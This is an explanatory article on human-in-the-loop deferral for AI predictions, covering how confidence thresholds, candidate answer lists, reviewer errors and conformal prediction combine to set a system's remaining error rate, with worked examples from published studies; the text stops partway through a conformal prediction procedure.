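# Human-in-the-loop deferral for AI predictions: returning several candidate answers to a person and the risk that remains

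## What happens when an uncertain prediction is handed to a person?

Human-in-the-loop deferral divides decisions between an AI system and a person. The system acts alone on predictions it makes with high confidence and passes the uncertain ones to a human reviewer, often with a short list of possible answers. The hope is that the system handles most of the work while the reviewer catches most of the mistakes.

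The idea of a classifier that may decline a case goes back to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s. Two research fields now study it. Selective prediction covers models that may decline to answer, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer also considers the person who answers instead. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys both fields and lists medical diagnosis, credit scoring and the screening of job candidates among the areas where declining can be better than risking a wrong answer.

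A wrong prediction may never reach a reviewer, and a reviewer can also get a case wrong. The remaining risk is the share of all cases, automated and reviewed, that end with a wrong answer. Most practical questions about deferral are about how much each kind of error contributes to that risk.

### One case, step by step

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a telehealth doctor who looks at patients' photographs of skin conditions with help from an image model. Suppose such a service automates part of the work. For a photograph of a rash, the model gives eczema a score of 0.48, psoriasis 0.31 and ringworm 0.14, with the last 0.07 spread over rarer conditions.

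The top score, 0.48, is the confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. Neural networks usually produce such scores with a function called softmax, which rescales the raw outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Hullman and colleagues point out that this rescaling does not make them trustworthy probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it scores at 0.8 turn out to be right, and many networks are not calibrated without further adjustment. An uncalibrated score can still sort cases usefully if wrong predictions tend to score lower than right ones, but a cut-off of 0.8 does not then mean a 20% chance of error.

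Next, the system compares the score with the operating threshold, the confidence below which a case goes to a person. At a threshold of 0.40, the service would record eczema without anyone looking at the photograph, while at 0.80 it would send the case to a reviewer. Raising the threshold sends more cases to reviewers. The deferral rate is the share of all cases that go to a person, and the automation rate is the share that do not.

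The reviewer receives the photograph and a candidate list, which contains the two or more possible answers shown for a deferred case, such as eczema and psoriasis. Many papers call this list a prediction set. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) studied this arrangement for question answering. When the top score fell below the threshold, their system returned two to five answers for a person to choose from. A list's length can also vary from case to case, as in conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds lists to contain the right answer at a chosen average rate.

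The rash can now end up with the wrong label in several ways:

- The threshold was 0.40, the system accepted eczema, and the patient has psoriasis. This is a silent error: a wrong prediction that was confident enough to escape review.
- The case went to the reviewer, but the patient has ringworm, which is not on the list. This is a missing answer.
- The patient has psoriasis, the list includes it, and the reviewer picks eczema anyway. This is a selection error.

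When the correct answer is missing from the list, a strict interface guarantees an error, however good the reviewer, because it accepts only listed answers. A lenient interface lets the reviewer give another answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) built both versions in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. Their lenient version had an "Other" option at the end of the list.

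Many benchmark studies leave out selection errors. Instead of having people choose answers, Varshney and Baral checked whether the correct answer was among those returned. This amounts to the perfect-reviewer assumption, that a person always picks the correct answer if it is shown. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) describes a system in which a language model refers difficult queries to a human expert, but it does not model the expert's error rate. Its accuracy figures cover only the queries that the AI answered. Both approaches are reasonable ways to compare models, but neither measures the error rate of a working system that includes a person.

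How much the remaining errors matter depends on the use. Varshney and Baral give film recommendations as an example of a tolerant application, where a wrong answer does little harm. In an intolerant application, such as a household robot or a biomedical system, a wrong answer can do serious harm.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

Anyone who reads further in this field will soon meet the word "coverage", and it has two unrelated meanings.

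In selective prediction, coverage is the automation rate, the percentage of cases that the model handles without human assistance (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026, *Too Much of the Same*). At 90% coverage, about 10% of cases go to a person. In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that the correct answer is on the candidate list, so 90% coverage means that about one list in ten lacks the right answer. It does not measure how many cases a person sees. Calling this second quantity "list coverage" would help avoid confusing the two.

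Varshney and Baral count coverage as 100% once people review every case the model declines to answer, because every case then gets an answer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) also reports "error coverage", the fraction of the model's mistakes that reach a reviewer.

The usual conformal guarantee for list coverage is an average over all cases, but a reviewer sees only the cases on which the model was uncertain. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that coverage on a selected group of cases may fall far below the nominal rate. Suppose that lists contain the right answer in 95% of all cases, that 30% of cases go to review, and that every failure falls among those 30%. The right answer is then missing from 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%, of the lists the reviewer sees. Estimating how often the answer will be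 missing therefore requires either measuring coverage on deferred cases or building the lists with a method that corrects for the selection.

### Three ways to defer

A system that defers a case to a person can show one suggestion, a list, or no suggestion. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes an assistant that can output the most likely label, a set of labels, or only a signal that the expert should label the case.

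If the reviewer sees no suggestion, the model can neither mislead nor help them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this form of deferral with clinicians, withholding the model's output on conditions where it was mostly wrong.

Decision support systems commonly show the reviewer a single suggested answer. This is an odd choice for deferred cases, because the suggestion is the prediction that was too uncertain for the system to act on. It makes sense only under a lenient interface, which lets the reviewer choose a different answer. If the reviewer could only confirm the suggestion, the outcome would be the same as if the model had answered alone. The suggestion may also pull the reviewer towards a wrong answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they learned that the system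 had deferred but did not see its prediction.

A list of candidate answers narrows the choice, and the reviewer can still pick the right answer when it was the model's second or third guess. However, Hullman and colleagues note that a plain prediction set doesn't show how credible each item is, so people have to find their own strategy for choosing from it. In a first small test on everyday images, with 15 people in each group, Babbar and colleagues found that participants were 76% accurate whether they saw one label or a list, but those who saw lists rated the model as more useful and more trustworthy.

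Babbar and colleagues later proposed a scheme that defers some cases to an expert with no label and shows the expert a list of candidate labels for the rest, so a person sees every case. Results from this design do not carry over directly to a system that automates its confident cases and shows lists only for the doubtful ones.

### An equation for the remaining risk

Ruggieri and Pugnana write the total risk of a deferring system as a sum of two parts, the model's risk on the cases it keeps and the person's risk on the rest. Splitting the human part according to whether the list contains the answer gives an equation with five quantities:

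- *d* is the deferral rate.
- *a* is the error rate among accepted cases.
- *m* is the share of candidate lists that lack the right answer.
- *s* is the selection error rate when the answer is listed.
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer supplies a missing answer, which is zero under a strict interface.

The system accepts a share 1 − *d* of all cases and gets a fraction *a* of them wrong, so silent errors make up (1 − *d*)*a* of the total. Among deferred cases, a share 1 − *m* have the answer on the list, and the reviewer fails on a fraction *s* of those. In the other *m* the answer is missing, and the reviewer fails unless he or she supplies it, which happens with probability *r*. Adding the pieces gives

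R = (1 − *d*)*a* + *d*[(1 − *m*)*s* + *m*(1 − *r*)]

Readers of published results can easily confuse *a* with (1 − *d*)*a*. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. The "selective risk", *a*, is the error rate among accepted predictions, which a patient would want to know once the system has accepted her case. The "generalized risk", (1 − *d*)*a*, is the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, and is the figure to use in a total.

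Suppose a model would get 20% of cases wrong if it answered everything. The threshold sends 30% of cases to review, the model errs on 5% of those it keeps, and the correct answer is missing from 20% of the lists given to reviewers. Silent errors then make up 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5% of all cases. The rest of the model's mistakes, 16.5% of all cases, are in the deferred group, where its top answer is wrong 55% of the time. The threshold therefore sends most of the model's mistakes to review, where the outcome depends on the person.

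| Who answers the deferred cases | Error on deferred cases | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with no review | 55% | 20.0% |
| Perfect reviewer, strict interface | 20% | 9.5% |
| Reviewer with *s* = 0.15, strict interface | 32% | 13.1% |
| Reviewer with *s* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.25, lenient interface | 27% | 11.6% |
| Reviewer with no list, wrong on 30% | 30% | 12.5% |

Deferral to a perfect reviewer cuts the error from 20% to 9.5%. A reviewer who chooses wrongly in 15% of the cases where the answer is listed loses about a third of that gain, and one who always clicks the top candidate loses all of it. The top candidate is right in 45% of deferred cases and the list contains the answer in 80%, so the second reviewer chooses wrongly in 35/80, or about 44%, of the cases where the answer is listed, and the total error returns to 20%.

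Yu and colleagues prove that sending a fixed group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy if and only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that group. In the example, the model is right on only 45% of the deferred cases, so a reviewer can easily do better. The threshold can be much higher, as Yu and colleagues found with a model that predicts days of dangerous water temperature for salmon in the Columbia River. On one group of escalated days, they calculated a break-even accuracy of 93.05%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the system less accurate. When they varied the accuracy of a simulated reviewer, the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%, as predicted.

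A reviewer with a list can be more accurate than the model but still less accurate than the same reviewer without a list. Under the strict interface, the reviewer in the table gets 32% of deferred cases wrong with a list and 30% without one, so the remaining risk is 13.1% with the list and 12.5% without it. The list does worse because it sometimes omits the right answer, and under the strict interface those omissions alone cause a 20% error rate. With these numbers, the list helps only if *s* is below 12.5%.

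*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) treats this comparison as a general problem. It defines the value of a piece of support information as the person's expected error without it minus their expected error with it, which can be negative. Under a limited budget, the best policy shows the information in the cases where its value is highest, and never where it is negative. In principle, a system could use this rule to decide case by case whether to show a candidate list. In practice, nobody observes the same person deciding the same case both with and without the information, so the difference has to be estimated from comparisons between people.

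In the table, the lenient interface has an error rate of 11.6%, which is lower than with no list, but that row assumes that people never use their freedom to leave the list to reject a correct candidate. Letting people supply their own answers reduces error on deferred cases by 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 points, and a rise in *s* from 15% to just over 21% would cancel that gain. This is a realistic worry, because when Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested their two interfaces with 2,751 people, accuracy was higher under the strict one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) justifies the restriction on the grounds that, without it, good performance depends on the person's sense of when to trust the list.

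### What a higher threshold can and cannot remove

Raising the threshold turns silent errors into reviewed cases, and a high enough threshold leaves no silent errors. But a case that was already under review keeps the same list, so if ringworm was missing from it at a threshold of 0.80, it is still missing at 0.95. Only a better model, a longer list or a reviewer who can go outside the list will recover it. In the worked example, missing answers under a strict interface account for 6 of the 9.5 points that remain with a perfect reviewer, and raising the threshold will not reduce those 6 points.

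A higher threshold changes the risk only through the cases it newly sends to review, where the reviewer's error rate replaces the model's. Suppose that the deferral rate rises from 30% to 50%, that the model errs on 10% of the newly deferred cases, and that 4% of the candidate lists for those cases lack the correct answer. Silent errors then fall by 2 percentage points. With a perfect reviewer, missing answers add back only 0.8 points, so the remaining risk drops from 9.5% to 8.3%.

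Benchmark results with a perfect reviewer always improve as the threshold goes up. If the list includes the model's top answer, the right answer can be missing only when the model was already wrong, so review can fix errors but never create them.

Sending more cases to a real reviewer can add errors. If people also choose wrongly on 15% of the new cases, about 18% of those cases end in error, compared with 10% for the model alone. The remaining risk rises from 13.1% to 14.8%. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since people should make fewer mistakes on easier cases. But risk could still rise wherever a reviewer is less reliable than a fairly confident model.

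A strict threshold withholds many correct predictions. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) used examples with known answers to find the threshold that let a model answer as many questions as possible while keeping its error rate within a stated tolerance. With a 10% tolerance, BLIP2, an image-and-language model from 2023, answered fewer than 4% of the questions in a visual reasoning test. It withheld about 94% of its correct answers. Current models are far better, so the figures are of historical interest, but the mechanism is the same. Each of those correct answers, if sent to a person, would need a review and might come back wrong.

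There is good evidence that a reviewer's error rate changes with the mix of cases they see, though the arithmetic above also treats it as fixed. Pesenti and colleagues first showed that deferral can skew this mix. On chest X-rays where only about 3% of the training images showed the condition of interest, systems set to defer a tenth of all cases sent between 38% and 48% of the rare class to review. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without suggestions, varying only the proportions of the two types drawn from the same pool. People who saw an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for people who saw nine smooth images in every ten. Long runs of the same answer may have made people doubt themselves and switch, though the analysis behind this explanation was exploratory.

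Workload may also matter. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with the number of cases already handled, whereas earlier work assumed it was constant. If tired reviewers make more mistakes, a higher deferral rate raises *s* on every case in the queue, including those that would have gone to review under the old threshold.

The threshold affects every term in the equation. It sets *d* directly, changes *a* and *m* by changing which cases fall on each side, and can shift *s* and *r* by changing the mix and volume of the reviewer's work. An estimate of the remaining risk at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the risk at another, unless someone has measured how people perform on the cases they would receive at the new threshold.

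## How far does error fall if the reviewer always picks the right candidate?

A perfect reviewer makes no selection errors, and a strict interface leaves no way to supply a missing answer. With *s* and *r* both at zero, the equation for the remaining risk shrinks to

R = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dm*

If the reviewer always picks the right candidate, the only remaining errors are silent errors and missing answers. Researchers can calculate both from a model's predictions and an answer key, without recruiting reviewers, so the assumption is convenient for benchmark studies.

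### Two answers from a very small model

Varshney and Baral ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They used BERT-mini, a model with 11.3 million parameters, tiny even for 2023, because a stronger model would have made too few mistakes for review to fix. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and tested it on 10,507 other SQuAD questions and on ten datasets it had not been trained on. The confidence score was the model's highest softmax probability. When the score fell below the threshold, the system returned its two best answers, but no person chose between them.

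The model got 34.15% of SQuAD questions wrong when it answered all of them alone. The remaining risk was 28.05% at a threshold of 0.6 and 26.3% at 0.8. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the risk fell from 68.33% with no review to 61.57% at 0.8. The gains at 0.8 were modest across all eleven datasets, ranging from 3 to almost 8 percentage points. Varshney and Baral suggest a high threshold for uses such as household robots, but at the highest one they report, their model would still get more than a quarter of SQuAD questions wrong.

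The paper also reports how many questions the model answered alone at various thresholds and how often it was wrong on them. It doesn't break down the error at 0.6, but the breakdown can be calculated from these figures. The model answered 56.23% of SQuAD questions alone and got 17.98% of those wrong, so silent errors made up about 10% of all questions. The other 18 points of error came from lists that lacked the right answer. Since 44% of questions went to review, this was about 41% of the lists.

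Without review, the model would have been wrong on 55% of the deferred questions. The second candidate therefore avoided about 6 errors in every 100 questions, and a person would have had to look at 44 pairs of answers to achieve that, or roughly seven pairs per error avoided. The same calculation for four of the other datasets gives worse ratios:

| Dataset, threshold 0.6 | Error with no review | Deferred | Silent errors | Missing answers | Remaining risk | Pairs reviewed per error avoided |
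|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 34% | 44% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 7 |
| RelationExtraction | 46% | 39% | 17% | 24% | 41% | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 42% | 35% | 29% | 64% | 9 |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 52% | 23% | 38% | 61% | 10 |
| DROP | 89% | 51% | 41% | 45% | 86% | 22 |

On HotpotQA, silent errors outnumbered missing answers. The model was wrong on 60% of the questions it answered confidently, and better lists would not fix those mistakes. On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, 88% of the lists lacked the right answer, so a second guess from the same model helped very little.

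Lists also tend to be worst for the lowest-confidence cases. At a threshold of 0.2, the system deferred only 3% of SQuAD questions, and about 70% of those lists lacked the answer, compared with 41% of the lists at a threshold of 0.6. An application that defers only its most doubtful cases may therefore send reviewers the least helpful lists.

Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The same calculation still applies to any system that returns a fixed number of candidates.

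### Why the risk could only fall

A perfect reviewer can fix the model's errors but never adds new ones. The remaining risk at any threshold is therefore the model's error rate without review, minus the share of all questions that the system defers and for which only the second answer is right.

A higher threshold never reduces the share subtracted from the error, so the error either falls or stays the same. On DROP, a threshold of 0.2 deferred about 4% of the questions and left the error unchanged at 88.69%.

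Error would fall even if the confidence scores were random, because deferring any question gives the system a second guess. A falling curve is therefore not evidence that the system defers the right cases or that people would choose well. The size of the fall relative to the number of reviews is more informative.

A real reviewer can also reject the model's first answer when it is right. At 0.6 on SQuAD, about 59% of the lists included the right answer, and the model's first choice was right for 45% of the deferred questions. A reviewer who chose wrongly in 24% of the cases where the right answer was listed would therefore do no better than the model alone. One who chose wrongly in 10% of those cases would lose about 2.6 of the 6.1 points gained. Varshney and Baral write that the reviewer need not be an expert in the task, which makes perfect choice even less likely.

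They justify counting every reviewed question as answered by arguing that recognising when no answer is good is very difficult, for people too, and takes more cognitive skill than picking the best one available. They give no experimental evidence for this, but it is plausible, because a reviewer can choose between two candidates just by comparing them but needs some independent idea of the right answer to reject both.

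The argument seems weaker for SQuAD. A reviewer who has the passage might find the answer by reading it, and an interface that lets reviewers type their own answer would then recover some of the 18 points of missing answers. The 28.05% figure is probably too low because it leaves out selection errors, but it may be too high for a system with such an interface. The benchmark doesn't show which effect is larger.

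### Rescoring the answers first

The model's own ranking alone determines which two answers are shown. Varshney and Baral also tried to improve that ranking with a second model, a method they call REToP ("Re-Examining Top N Predictions").

To build it, they ran the question-answering model on its training questions and marked each of its top answers right or wrong. They then trained a classifier to estimate whether a proposed answer was right, given the passage and the question. The wrong examples were the model's own plausible mistakes rather than random phrases, so the classifier had to learn fairly fine distinctions.

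When the original system abstains, the classifier scores each of its top ten answers. REToP combines the two scores as

*c* = *α* *s*<sub>q</sub> + (1 − *α*) *s*<sub>a</sub>

where *s*<sub>q</sub> is the question-answering model's probability for the answer, *s*<sub>a</sub> is the classifier's score and *α* is a weight, set to 0.6 in the main results. If the best combined score passes the threshold, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it still abstains.

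REToP usually doesn't change the answer. At a threshold of 0.5 on SQuAD, the original system abstained on 3,411 questions, and REToP answered 1,110 of them. In 924 of those cases it kept the original top answer, but its confidence rose above the threshold. In the other 186 it switched, which raised the number of right answers from 87 to 116.

Answering more questions usually raises the error rate, so Varshney and Baral compared REToP with the original system when both answered the same share of questions. At a threshold of 0.6 on SQuAD, REToP raised the share answered from 56.23% to 63.73%, and 19.19% of the answers were wrong. If the original system had lowered its threshold to answer the same share, 20.24% would have been wrong, which is 1.05 points more. Varshney and Baral repeated this comparison at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Over all eleven datasets, the differences added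 up to 129.33, an average of about 0.23 points for each of more than 500 comparisons.

In another variant, the system shows a person two answers when REToP is confident and abstains otherwise. Its total risk improvement was 337.81. Varshney and Baral warn against comparing this directly with 129.33, because this variant returns two answers while the other method can return only one. They still take the gap as a sign that REToP has room to improve.

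At 0.6 on SQuAD, the variant would also leave 36% of the questions unanswered, and a person would see lists for about 7.5%. Its error rate is therefore not a remaining risk as the equation defines it, because the equation requires every case to end with an answer.

### A strong model and a perfect expert

BERT-mini made so many mistakes that almost any help would have been useful. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson tested three much stronger models from 2025 on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. All three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Working alone, Qwen3 235B got 2.8% of the questions wrong, OpenAI's o3 3.8% and DeepSeek R1 5.8%.

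Their first design, "Ask", treats long reasoning by the model as a warning sign because it tends to accompany wrong answers. To defer 10% of questions, the system sends the 10% with the longest reasoning to an expert, who answers them without a candidate list. Deferring 7.5% of questions cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest to below 1%. DeepSeek R1's fell to about 3% when the system deferred 20%, though most of that drop had already occurred at 7.5%. Deferral did not improve o3's error rate. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that OpenAI's optimisation of the thinking process has made length a weaker signal.

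Zellinger and Thomson deliberately measured error only on the questions the model kept, so that the results wouldn't improve automatically as more questions went to the expert. Even if o3's reasoning length carries no information, deferring 7.5% of its questions to a perfect expert lowers the total error from 3.8% to about 3.5%, simply because the expert answers those questions correctly. Measured by total error, deferral would appear to help, but their measure showed no gain.

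However, it leaves out the expert, who Zellinger and Thomson assume answers instantly and perfectly. In the Qwen3 test, about 38 questions went to the expert, and the model would have got about ten of them wrong. If the expert erred on one in ten of the 38, that would add about 0.75 points to a total error rate of just under 1%, roughly doubling it. The sample is also small for a claim about error rates near zero, since the whole improvement comes from about ten questions.

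Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge the problem and call part of it "accuracy drag". If people and models find the same questions hard, an expert will do worse on the deferred questions than on a typical set. They recommend choosing experts by their performance on difficult questions alone, and leave modelling human error to later work.

The second design, "Fail Fast, or Ask", is meant to save time. Llama 3.1 405B, a model without the long reasoning step, is given each question first. It took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 126 for Qwen3, but alone it got 30.6% wrong. Depending on Llama's estimated confidence, the system returns Llama's answer, passes the question to the reasoning model, or sends it straight to the expert.

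When the faster model handled 60% of the questions, average response time fell by 38% for the Qwen3 system and 37% for the DeepSeek one. The savings were smaller than expected because the faster model took the easy questions, leaving the reasoning model with those that take longest. But the Qwen3 system's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 99% to 93%, averaged over deferral rates from 0 to 20%. The resulting 7% error rate is more than twice Qwen3's error rate without human help.

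The response times also leave out the expert's time. If an expert needed ten minutes per question and received 7.5% of questions, the average response time would rise by 45 seconds with or without the faster model in front. The 38% saving would then be closer to 28%.

### Replacing the perfect reviewer with a number

Assuming that the reviewer is always right can affect how a system sets its thresholds as well as how researchers score it. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) combines a small language model, a larger one and a human expert. Its objective adds up the models' errors on the cases they keep, the cost of computing and a fixed penalty for each case sent to the expert. The penalty could account for a constant human error rate, but not one that rises on harder cases. The system also treats the correct answer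 as known after every deferral and uses it to adjust the thresholds. In a real deployment, that answer would come from the expert, so the expert's mistakes could influence which later cases go to review.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it unrealistic to assume that human input is always correct. Their models first predict understandable features, such as "red" or "round", and then use them to choose a label. The training objective penalises human mistakes as well as the model's, and on synthetic data the researchers simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. When the penalty for deferring was close to zero, one of their systems left every final decision to the simulated person and reached 100% accuracy, since there is no reason to automate anything if the reviewer is perfect and review carries no penalty. The researchers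 still had to treat people as infallible about the features in one image dataset, because it contained no human answers about those features.

Some studies assume that reviewers correct only some of the mistakes they receive. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), the system deferred 27.7% of cases, and one scenario had reviewers correcting 70% of the mistakes among them. The paper labels this scenario hypothetical and not validated by clinicians. Its figures imply about 5,000 cases, with some 860 mistakes sent to review and 560 not sent. Correcting all 860 would leave 11% of cases wrong, while correcting 70% would leave 16%. Reviewers would also receive about 520 correct predictions, and any they changed would add to the errors.

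An imperfect reviewer also increases the amount of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. They assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of deferred cases correctly. Under that assumption, no threshold could lift overall accuracy above 90%, because the agents' accepted answers were right less than 90% of the time.

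They then repeated the analysis with other reviewer success rates. Averaged over a range of accuracy targets, the share of cases going to review was 38.9% with a perfect reviewer, 53.0% with one who was right 90% of the time and 76.3% with one who was right 80% of the time. With the 80% reviewer, 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target sent every case to a person. A benchmark that assumes perfect review can therefore badly underestimate both the staff a system needs and its errors.

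Chatrath and colleagues did not measure their reviewers' accuracy either, and they note that it may change with the cases the threshold selects. But they calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet its target. For a target of 76% overall accuracy, that rate was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, although the two agents were almost equally accurate alone. A hospital could compare its own reviewers' success rate with these figures, provided it tested them on the cases the system would defer.

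## How many candidates should the system return?

Varshney and Baral's system showed two answers for each question it deferred, however doubtful the question was. A longer list would have left out the right answer less often but given the reviewer more to check. Chow's early rule avoided this choice because it either gave one answer or declined the case. In *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, Ha (1997) proposed an intermediate option called class-selective rejection, in which the classifier rules out only the unlikely classes in an ambiguous case and keeps the rest. Ha looked for the best trade-off between the error rate and the average number of classes kept. An error here means that the right class is not among those kept, so in a deferred case the right answer would be missing from the reviewer's list.

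### A price for each candidate

Suppose that a missing answer costs 1 and that each candidate on the list costs *λ*. If the model gives class *k* a probability *p*<sub>k</sub>, the expected cost of a list is the chance that it lacks the right answer plus *λ* times its length. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, rearrange this as

cost = 1 + the sum of (*λ* − *p*<sub>k</sub>) over the classes on the list

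Each class adds its own term to the expected loss, so the system can decide on each one separately. Including a class lowers the expected loss if its probability is above *λ* and raises it if the probability is below, so the best list contains every class whose probability exceeds *λ*.

The doubtful rash from the first section had probabilities of 0.48 for eczema, 0.31 for psoriasis and 0.14 for ringworm. For comparison, take a clear rash with 0.93, 0.04 and 0.02. The costs of three possible lists are:

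| List | Clear rash, *λ* = 0.10 | Doubtful rash, *λ* = 0.10 | Doubtful rash, *λ* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | **0.17** | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Eczema, psoriasis | 0.23 | 0.41 | **0.61** |
| Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm | 0.31 | **0.37** | 0.67 |

With a penalty of 0.10 per candidate, the system returns one candidate for the clear rash and three for the doubtful one. Raising the penalty to 0.20 removes ringworm from the doubtful rash's list. The penalty also limits the length of any list. A list can have at most nine candidates at a penalty of 0.10 and at most one at 0.5, because each candidate's probability must exceed the penalty and the probabilities of all classes sum to 1.

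Choosing *λ* is the hard part. In the equation for the remaining risk, a longer list lowers *m*, the share of lists that lack the answer, but may raise *s*, the rate at which reviewers reject a correct candidate. Suppose a reviewer with the two-item list chooses wrongly in 10% of the cases where the answer is listed, and so gets 0.79 × 0.90, or about 71%, of such rashes right. Adding ringworm raises the chance that the answer is listed to 93%, so the third candidate is worth showing unless it raises *s* above about 23.5%. A fixed *λ* also assumes that the fifth candidate burdens a reviewer as much as the second, which only experiments with people can check.

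Ha's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a real model only estimates them. In a second paper, *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR* (1997), Ha tested the rule on handwritten digits, with a neural network estimating the probabilities. The rule still gave a better trade-off than two heuristic rules.

### Horiuchi's objection

Probabilities must add up to one, so each extra plausible class leaves less for the others. If two conditions share the probability equally, each has 0.5, and both pass a threshold of 0.25. If five share it equally, each has 0.2 and none passes. Ha's rule then returns only the single best class, even though this is one of the most ambiguous cases possible.

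Horiuchi instead proposed ranking the classes by probability and ending the list at the first large drop. With five equally likely classes there is no drop, so the system lists all five. This rule also avoids arbitrary cuts. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.05, a cutoff of 0.30 keeps two classes and drops a third that is almost as likely. Ending the list at the first gap of at least 0.10 keeps all three.

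Ha's rule guarantees the fewest missing answers for a given average length, but Horiuchi's gap rule does not. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) compared the two on 16 datasets. Ha's rule had the better overall trade-off on eight and Horiuchi's on seven, with one tie. A rule based on the ratio between successive scores beat both on almost all of the datasets. The scores in this test were based on distances to the centre of each class and did not have to add up to one. Ha's proof doesn't cover such scores, so the test mainly shows that the best rule depends on the kind of score a model produces.

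The five-way tie is less of a problem for a system with a reviewer. With a penalty of 0.25 for each candidate listed, none of the five is worth including, so the best option is an empty list. The system could then send the case to a person without suggestions. The danger is that the system falls back to a single class, which software could treat as a confident answer.

### Fixed and variable lists

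Ha's rule gives lists of different lengths, while many systems always return the top *k* answers. Lorieul and colleagues compare the two with an example in which one third of cases have only one possible class, one third have two equally likely classes, and one third have three. A fixed list of two misses the answer in a third of the three-way cases, or one case in nine overall. A list that varies from one to three candidates as needed also averages two, but always includes the answer. A fixed list would need three candidates to do as well.

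The fixed list wastes its second place in the clear cases. Moving that place to a three-way case would raise the chance of including the answer there by a third. More generally, whenever a class left out of one case's list is more likely than a class included in another's, adding the first and dropping the second raises list coverage without changing the average length. Applying the same probability cut-off to every case leaves no such swaps to make.

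Variable-length lists have no advantage over fixed-length ones if all cases are ambiguous in the same way. For example, if every case is a toss-up between two classes, both methods return two candidates. Lorieul and colleagues prove that the gain is zero exactly when a single probability cut-off separates the *k*th most likely class from the next one in every case.

Real data are usually more varied. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lorieul and colleagues used an existing image model to compare lists of exactly five candidates with lists that varied in length but averaged five. The variable lists omitted the right answer 37% less often. With an average of three candidates, the reduction was about 41% for butterflies and moths and about 16% each for plants and fungi. The model's probabilities did not need to be well calibrated for variable lists to do better. On CIFAR-10,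 a set of small images in ten classes, variable lists cut the rate of missing answers, averaged over all list lengths, from 1.28% to 0.88%, and recalibrating the model lowered it only to 0.87%.

These figures probably overstate how much variable-length lists help a reviewer, because part of the gain comes from shortening the lists for easy cases, and a deferring system handles most of those alone. In the three-group example, once the system automates the clear third of cases, a fixed list needs three candidates and a variable list averages 2.5, so the saving falls from one candidate per case to half a candidate.

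Some variable-length lists are also too long to use. On ImageNet, three quarters had fewer than five candidates, but 5% had more than 20 and the longest had 78. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise that limits both the average length and the length of any single list. If a case's list would exceed the limit, a deferral system might do better to send the case to the reviewer with no list.

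*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes the two main approaches to setting the cut-off. An operator can fix the average length of the list and minimise how often it omits the right answer, or fix the rate of omissions and minimise the average length. Chzhen and colleagues point out that fixing the average length requires only unlabelled cases, because candidates can be counted without knowing the right answer. Controlling omissions requires labelled cases, and in their ImageNet tests it took more cases to find a stable cut-off this way.

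### Choosing the cut-off with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the second approach. The operator chooses *ε*, the acceptable share of lists without the right answer, and the method finds a cut-off that meets it. The most practical version, often called split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
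2. Give each one a score for how badly the model did on it. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, work out the score that each possible label would have if it were right, and list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

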